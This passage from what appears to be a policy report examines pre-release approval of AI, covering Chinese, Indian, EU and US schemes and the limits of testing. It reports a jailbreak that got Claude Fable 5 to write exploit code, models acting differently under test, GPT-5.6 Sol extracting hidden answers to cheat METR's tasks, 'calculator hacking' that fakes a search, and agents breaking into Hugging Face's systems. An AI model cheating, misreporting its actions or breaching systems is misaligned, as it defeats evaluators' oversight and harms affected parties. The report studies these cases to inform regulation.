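| Evaluation | How the tool performs on applications it has not seen, overall and for each group |
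| Operation | Whether its accuracy drifts as jobs and applicants change, and what happens to complaints |
| Retirement | Who switches it off, and what happens to the applicants' data |

The first and last stages are useful because they can catch problems that a test of the finished software would miss. A tool can pass every test in the evaluation stage and still go wrong two years later, after the employer starts hiring for jobs that didn't exist when the company trained the tool.

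Suppose the evaluation shows that the tool shortlists 40% of younger applicants and 28% of equally qualified older ones. The protocol requires somebody to record that result and sign it, which is more than many companies would otherwise do, but it can't make the company treat a gap of 12 percentage points as too big. Employees who assess the tool also have a reason to pass it, because failing it would delay a product that pays their salaries. Outsiders do not normally see the most revealing of the three documents. *capAI* describes a procedure but does not report a trial of it, so it provides no evidence that systems assessed this way treat people better.

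### China examines chatbots before they open to the public

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must pass a security assessment and complete a filing if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every public chatbot. The rules would not normally cover a hiring tool that a company uses only for its own recruitment. They are separate from China's compulsory ethics reviews.

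The provider, or an assessor it hires, tests the service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there examine the documents and test the model with their own questions before passing the case to the national office. If the regulator accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list. A company that builds an application on a model that someone else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration.

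The provider tests for 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, grew out of a technical document of February 2024 that set these minimum figures:

| What the provider checks | Size of the test | Pass mark |
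|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 samples | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

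The last row limits how often a chatbot can refuse questions it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without that limit, a provider could pass by having its chatbot refuse anything remotely political. The standard therefore limits both harmful answers and needless refusals, whereas American and European proposals for approval rarely set a numerical limit on refusals.

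These pass marks suit harms that are frequent and fairly mild. A chatbot can fail 100 of the 1,000 risk questions and still pass, which is tolerable if the failures are rude remarks about a region but not if one of them is a working recipe for a nerve agent. Much of the test also concerns loyalty to the state, so a high score mostly shows that the provider has trained its model to give answers the government accepts.

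The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total passed 600 that November. These figures exclude the simpler registrations. The compulsory check has not stopped Chinese companies from offering chatbots, but the regulator publishes its acceptances and not its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants failed or gave up.

There is less evidence on delay. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Baidu spent some of those five and a half months waiting for the rules themselves, and perhaps some finishing the product. In 2024 the *Financial Times* interviewed an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou that had failed its first attempt and received no clear explanation. The company guessed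 at the problem, adjusted its model and passed the second time, after months. It evidently needed more information than the published pass marks provided. This is only one unnamed company, though, and later applicants have had more precedents to learn from.

### India asks for permission and changes its mind

On 1 March 2024 India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-tested" or unreliable. Platforms also had to label these models with a warning that their answers might be wrong, and to report within 15 days what they had done to comply. The advisory came shortly after Google's Gemini model angered ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

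The ministry did not define "under-tested" or specify a test, an application form or a deadline for its own reply. Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious company could have concluded that it needed permission for every model. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory under India's existing internet rules could create a duty to seek permission.

Investors and founders, including the head of the AI search company Perplexity, attacked the plan within days. On 4 March the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, an exemption the text did not contain. He also presented permission as insurance for platforms against lawsuits from users. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but no longer required permission. India has not returned to the idea, and its national AI guidelines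 of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

India's ministry announced a veto without setting up what it needed to operate one, and it withdrew the rule before anybody could learn whether officials would have used it well. The episode therefore doesn't prove that approval rules fail when applied to the industry, though opponents could cite it that way. It does illustrate the harm that a rule with unclear coverage can do in two weeks, especially to small companies that can't afford a lawyer to tell them whether it applies to them.

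### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government a role in the release of the most capable models, though it does not use the word "permission". It directs officials to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the scheme.

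Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer may ask the government whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model after the officials' 30-day period, so the public may wait longer. The partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

More than a week earlier, Trump had cancelled the release of a stricter draft, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some of those involved wanted compulsory testing. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who is still influential, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period, and pushed for the clause that rules out licensing.

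A developer can refuse to take part without a penalty. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden warn clients that a company that refuses could find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. They also see continuity with 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from developers to test their systems before release.

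### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models that Anthropic had already released. These controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods to foreigners. The dates come mainly from two Anthropic accounts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

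| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It can't check users' nationality in real time, so it shuts both models down for everyone. |
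| 26 June | The government allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide. |

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, meaning prompt it in a way that bypasses its safeguards, and so reach the hacking abilities of the underlying model. Amazon researchers had written a report on one such method. They got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the concern, and officials described their evidence only verbally.

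Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. When it repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model the same evening. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covers only what was in the Amazon report. In its newsletter, *AISN #75*, the Center for AI Safety gave the better argument for intervening. It argued that if Fable's safeguards were easy to bypass, the model could pose a national security risk large enough to justify government action if it came from any other technology. That argument depends on how easy the safeguards were to bypass. Anthropic reported that in thousands of hours of attempts, no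 tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Nationality was a poor measure of danger. The directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while a hospital in Britain lost it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the directive "simply cartoonish", given that the same administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw it as punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Others thought the company had brought it on itself, and the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps calling its product a weapon.

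To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong, even though the department had ordered the suspension.

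Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for government testing. The company presents these as its own commitments, partly continuing earlier work, rather than as conditions for lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, by contrast, wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Citing Politico, Bove (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

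Anthropic's most persuasive complaint was that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would halt new releases across the industry, because it suspects that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. An approver would need to say how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion.

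American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic had no decision it could rely on. A formal approval process might have prevented the confusion of 12 June, or led to a refusal before anyone depended on the model. It would not have solved the underlying problem, since someone can find a jailbreak three days after launch just as easily when the model has been approved.

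### OpenAI's staggered release

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved. This time the government acted before the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Its source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

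OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The limited launch followed on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the general launch came on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman mentioned "many changes" after discussions with officials, and that their technical abilities impressed him. Without knowing what the changes were, outsiders can't judge whether the two weeks made the model safer.

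Seeing a competitor lose its best product may have been part of why OpenAI gave in, but the company had been discussing the release with the administration since before the Fable directive. The White House denies that it approves releases, and in law it is correct: "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In practice, a company that receives such a request from the White House has to guess what would happen if it declined, and the Commerce Department's recent directive was one example of what could.

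### A framework nobody outside can read

On 4 August the White House showed the leading developers the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and they agreed to it. The administration did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described its contents using accounts from people familiar with the briefing and other news reports. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but her source said that it does not clearly define either phrase. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

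During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees would apparently have only limited access to it. If the government enforces this, the framework would cover the use of a powerful model inside the company before release, which most approval proposals miss. The precaution was topical because OpenAI had recently disclosed that AI agents running on an unreleased model had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

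Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved", which would favour the companies taking part in the arrangement. Open models are exempt, but some of their makers see the exemption as a disadvantage because they may have no way to get the same informal approval. Adam Thierer, who opposes compulsory approval, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, objects to the secrecy just as strongly.

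A more technical criticism is that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agencies able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, should check the assessments, and that the government should publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass published ones, but it is harder to justify secrecy about who is eligible for early access.

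Few facts have emerged about how the reviews work in practice. In the most visible delay in September, OpenAI itself chose to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, after concluding that the model could reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's internal safety rules. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI then offered the model to selected organisations first, kept its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, and promised wider access within days. A company will sometimes hold back a product even when no one can veto its release, although OpenAI also knew that the government was watching.

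The Trump administration also temporarily interrupted safety testing in Britain by informally asking developers not to share models before release with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get the two companies' new models. The administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British scheme is also voluntary, so the institute had no legal means of insisting on access.

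### How far the evidence reaches

Of the four schemes, only China's has had an outside body routinely making release decisions for years. No one can compare Chinese chatbots with similar ones that skipped the process, so it is impossible to tell how much harm the scheme has prevented. Its success in processing hundreds of services is relevant to a country considering approval for ordinary chatbots, but less so to a test for catastrophic risks, where a single wrong answer may matter and the tester can't just count unacceptable replies.

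Europe will not begin to produce evidence on hiring tools until about 2028, and most of it will concern self-assessment. If many properly documented tools turn out to be biased, that would suggest that makers are poor judges of their own products, but it would not show that an outside assessor would have done better. The notified bodies' decisions on biometric systems could offer a comparison, if the EU publishes enough about them.

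The American case is the most useful for judging the alternative to formal approval because it shows what a government may do when it suddenly wants a statutory procedure and has none. Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks under a law meant for exports, and the directive did not spell out the grounds. A statute could have required written reasons and an appeal, but it would not necessarily have been quicker. A provisional suspension could last 45 days under the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors wrote partly to bring such powers under control.

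## Whether tests before release can show that a system is acceptable

Drug regulators know roughly what a good trial looks like, but nobody yet has an equally settled way to test whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control. Opponents of compulsory approval conclude that an approver would be giving official approval based on guesswork. Supporters reply that companies develop better tests when they need the results to sell their products, so compulsory testing would help to develop the science of testing that is now missing.

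Which side is right may depend on what a law requires first. Khan's critique of OpenAI's blueprint describes a list of duties that rely on methods nobody has built. There is no accepted measure of loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and testers have not agreed on how to test even for hacking or weapons risks. Agreeing on definitions can take as long as developing methods. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. Khan compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

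### What a test has to do

A test can support a decision only if it measures the right thing, predicts how the system will behave in use, and has a pass mark that somebody can defend. Suppose a tester gives the hiring tool 10,000 old applications and checks how often it picks the people whom the employer hired. If past recruiters favoured two universities, the tool can score 95% by copying that preference, because the test measures agreement with recruiters rather than skill at finding good workers. Better data from a bank might fix that, but the tool might do worse at a hospital. If it does well at both, someone still has to decide whether a score of 90% is good enough.

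Rare failures are hard to rule out even with a perfect test. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. That may be good enough for a hiring tool, but ruling out a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations with the same confidence would take about 30 million clean trials. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which includes attackers looking for requests that the tester left out.

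### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases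 of sepsis, or 67%, although it raised an alert for 18% of patients. It caught only 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Epic tested its model against a poor measure of sepsis. It counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore got credit for finding cases that doctors had already found. The researchers and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. An approver who accepted Epic's definition could have checked every calculation and still passed the model.

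Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three studies.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the original in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures. But to catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, and between 74% and 87% of the alerts were still false.

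The choice of measure also changed the result. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the new version scored 0.90 when the researchers counted each visit once and 0.76 when they counted every prediction made during it. A regulator with a pass mark of 0.8 could approve or refuse the same software, depending on which measure it used. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

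Despite the bad results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Choosing which errors count

An approver with accurate measurements still has to choose a pass mark, sometimes on ethical grounds. The hiring tool made mistakes at the same rate in two ethnic groups, but its shortlist was less reliable for one of them. A developer who makes the shortlist equally reliable for both groups can make the error rates unequal.

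Suppose judges use a tool that labels defendants as high or low risk for committing another offence if released before trial. Testers follow 1,000 people from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
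| People who do not reoffend but have the high-risk label | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

Each label indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, so a judge can interpret it without knowing the defendant's group. But a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in the other group. The tool would therefore meet a certification standard that requires labels to indicate the same likelihood in both groups, but not one that requires equal error rates.

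More testing can't settle this, because the groups reoffend at different rates, just as the hiring tool's two groups differed in how many people were qualified. The developer could demand stronger evidence before labelling people in group A "high risk", but then the label would mean a higher chance of reoffending for them than for group B. Unless the standard specifies which kind of fairness takes priority, each developer can pick the measure on which its tool does best.

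The figures in the first row may also be wrong. Police and courts record arrests and convictions, not offences, so heavier policing of group A could explain some of the difference between 500 and 300. A tester who used the same records would repeat the error, much as Epic did with hospital bills.

### How approved medical devices have fared

AI medical devices are the closest example of a large set of AI products that a regulator has let onto the market. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counted more than 878 in the FDA's middle risk class by March 2024, and the annual number was rising. Most help doctors read scans. Nearly all reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which doesn't require a new study on patients.

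Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events. A recall can mean a correction as well as removal from the market. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had almost three times the odds of a recall.

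A newer study makes that last result look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days. Only 13 of those 43 had reported clinical studies, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which had assembled the list of devices.

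| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without a clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In the first two rows, recalls were two thirds lower for devices with clinical studies, but the studies may not explain the whole difference. Hardware has its own faults, and devices with and without studies may differ in other ways. Ren and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to account for more than 30 characteristics. For a typical scanner with built-in AI and no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Recalls were so rare that both estimates were very uncertain, and there might be no difference.

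Clinical studies probably help, though nobody knows how much. The problems most often reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them, including failures to use the software as the maker expected. A trial in a working hospital might reveal such problems, which a test on stored scans would miss.

The other 95% of devices are not necessarily safe, because a doctor may never learn that software overlooked a tumour, and makers can't recall a device for a fault that nobody has noticed. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release.

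### What testers of frontier models can establish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour afterwards. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure the skill they are meant to measure, and high scores do not reliably predict what happens in use. In one study the report cites, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a system will be used. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed some models' safeguards. The report warns that the risk is not necessarily low just because testers find none.

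Models can sometimes also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it looks.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far a result can depend on the tester's choices. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person takes. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the result in three ways.

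| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI progress. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but if a regulator made a decision on such grounds, the developer would have a strong case for appealing a refusal, and critics would have a strong case for appealing an approval.

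The evaluators also depended on OpenAI, which had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on confidential information. METR told readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had relied partly on OpenAI's statements about the model and could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, it may be safer, or it may have learned to hide what it does. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot show which is true, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

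Reviewers can also examine a developer's argument instead of testing its model. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed that argument (2026) and originally concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. Under drug-style approval, an inadequate argument is enough for a refusal, even though it does not show that the model is dangerous.

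The best evidence that testing can improve with practice comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write one instead. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies as forecasts and compared them with the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

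The forecasts were still rough. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They think their method would have caught this fault before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, if OpenAI had been using the method then.

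An approver could require such forecasts and score them afterwards, so that over several releases officials would learn which developers' predictions to trust. Officials could also check the forecasts themselves using public collections of conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried this with chats from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. Requiring and checking forecasts would create some of the missing science that supporters of compulsory testing hope for, and officials wouldn't need a veto to do it.

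Testing a random sample of ordinary conversations would work for common faults, but an attacker's requests look nothing like such a sample. The jailbreak that preceded the Fable 5 directive became known after government testers had examined the model's safeguards.

### When the system or its use changes

Even a good test shows only how a system behaved on the day of the test. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one OpenAI model than between that model and its successor. Changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. Approving each new model but ignoring later adjustments would therefore miss much of the variation. A plan agreed in advance, like those the FDA accepts for device software, can cover expected updates, but not an ability that nobody foresaw.

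One answer is staged release, in which the developer starts with a small group of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. If the first group has a million conversations, a fault as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would occur about 350 times, and somebody would probably notice. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing. Staged release also limits the damage from common faults, because fewer people encounter them. It offers much less protection against a fault that is catastrophic the first time it occurs.

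Approving each use separately deals with settings that the tests did not cover. Under Saparning's scheme, a hospital's sepsis alarm would need a decision for that hospital, and the approver could attach conditions such as extra logs, a human veto or an earlier reassessment. The approver could also turn away an application with missing evidence before scoring it. The second Epic study supports deciding hospital by hospital, since hospitals needed very different alarm settings. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each health system test the model on its own patients, which would be cheaper than asking a regulator to do it hundreds of times.

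The scheme is harder to apply to a frontier model because it requires a numerical score for alignment. METR could not get a reliable figure even for the length of software task that Sol could complete.

The remaining option is to keep testing after release. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, agreements that CAISI announced with developers in May 2026 cover assessment both before and after release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release. It instead recommends continuous assessment by evaluators with access to the developer's staff and internal systems.

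Continued testing protects people only if somebody has to act on the results. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could give AI devices a time-limited clearance, which would lapse unless the maker supplied data confirming that the device worked. Under such a rule, Epic would have had to produce better evidence for its original sepsis model or stop supplying it, and hospitals could not have kept using it without that evidence.

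## What approval costs and how long it delays release

Better tests take time and money, and under compulsory approval a company can't sell its product until the tests are finished. Decades of records show what it costs to approve drugs, aircraft and reactors. The evidence on AI consists of forecasts, a few weeks of experience from the summer of 2026, and many arguments by analogy with the FDA.

### Fees and waiting times

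The FDA charges $4.6 million to review a new drug application that contains clinical data, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, puts the 1993 fee at $100,000. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists lower fees for devices, at $636,732 for a full application and $28,653 for a 510(k), the route for devices that resemble one already on sale.

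For new drugs, the evidence takes much longer to produce than to review. *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* puts the median time from a company's first application to test a drug on people to the drug's approval at about seven years. The FDA's review is a small part of that. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports a median review time of 9.9 months for drugs approved between mid-2012 and 2022. A careful company would run some of the trials even if no law required them, so the approval requirement doesn't account for all seven years.

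| Approval | Charge for the review | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | $4.6 million | Median of 9.9 months |
| Device, premarket approval | $636,732 | FDA goal of 180 days, or longer with an outside panel |
| Device, 510(k) | $28,653 | FDA goal of 90 days |
| New type of aircraft | None for American makers | 5 to 9 years |
| NuScale's reactor design | The NRC bills by the hour | About three and a half years |
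| Ethics review of one study at 43 clinics | Varies | 52 to 798 days |

These times start at different points, so the rows are hard to compare. The FAA's estimate for aircraft includes much of the maker's own design and testing, while the FDA's goals for devices include only the days when the application is under agency review. NuScale, an American company, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its application before the nuclear regulator began the review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

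The last row comes from *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), in which Green, Lowery and colleagues describe seeking approval for one low-risk study from the ethics committees of 43 veterans' clinics. The median approval took 286 days. One committee exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quicker "expedited" review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers spent about 4,680 staff hours on the process. American rules now require a single committee for most federally funded studies at several sites. A scheme that required a separate decision for every hospital installing a sepsis alarm would risk the same delays and workload.

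### Drug lag after 1962

Critics of the FDA use the term "drug lag" for the delay before a drug available abroad reaches American patients. Some also use it for drugs that companies never develop because approval costs too much. Most of the research concerns the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked.

Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that successive drug applications by the company Parke-Davis grew from 27 pages in 1938 to 430 in 1958, 12,370 in 1962 and about 72,000 in 1968. Companies also introduced fewer new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) in the United States, with 233 from 1957 to 1961 but only 76 from 1967 to 1971.

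In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of the decline the law had caused. He used the relationship between demand for medicine and the number of new drugs from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by wasting less on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because there was less competition. He put the net loss at $250–350 million a year.

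The $100 million is the most disputed part. Peltzman reasoned that if drug companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug should have fallen as doctors found out. Sales hardly fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson answered that doctors kept prescribing some drugs that experts thought almost nobody should take. If he was right, steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works.

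Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found a different weakness in Peltzman's estimate of the shortfall, which included the effects of other changes after 1962. Scientists might have already found the easy drugs, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better safety tests might have raised costs without any new law. To separate these causes from the law's effect, they compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science and suffered more from thalidomide, but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971.

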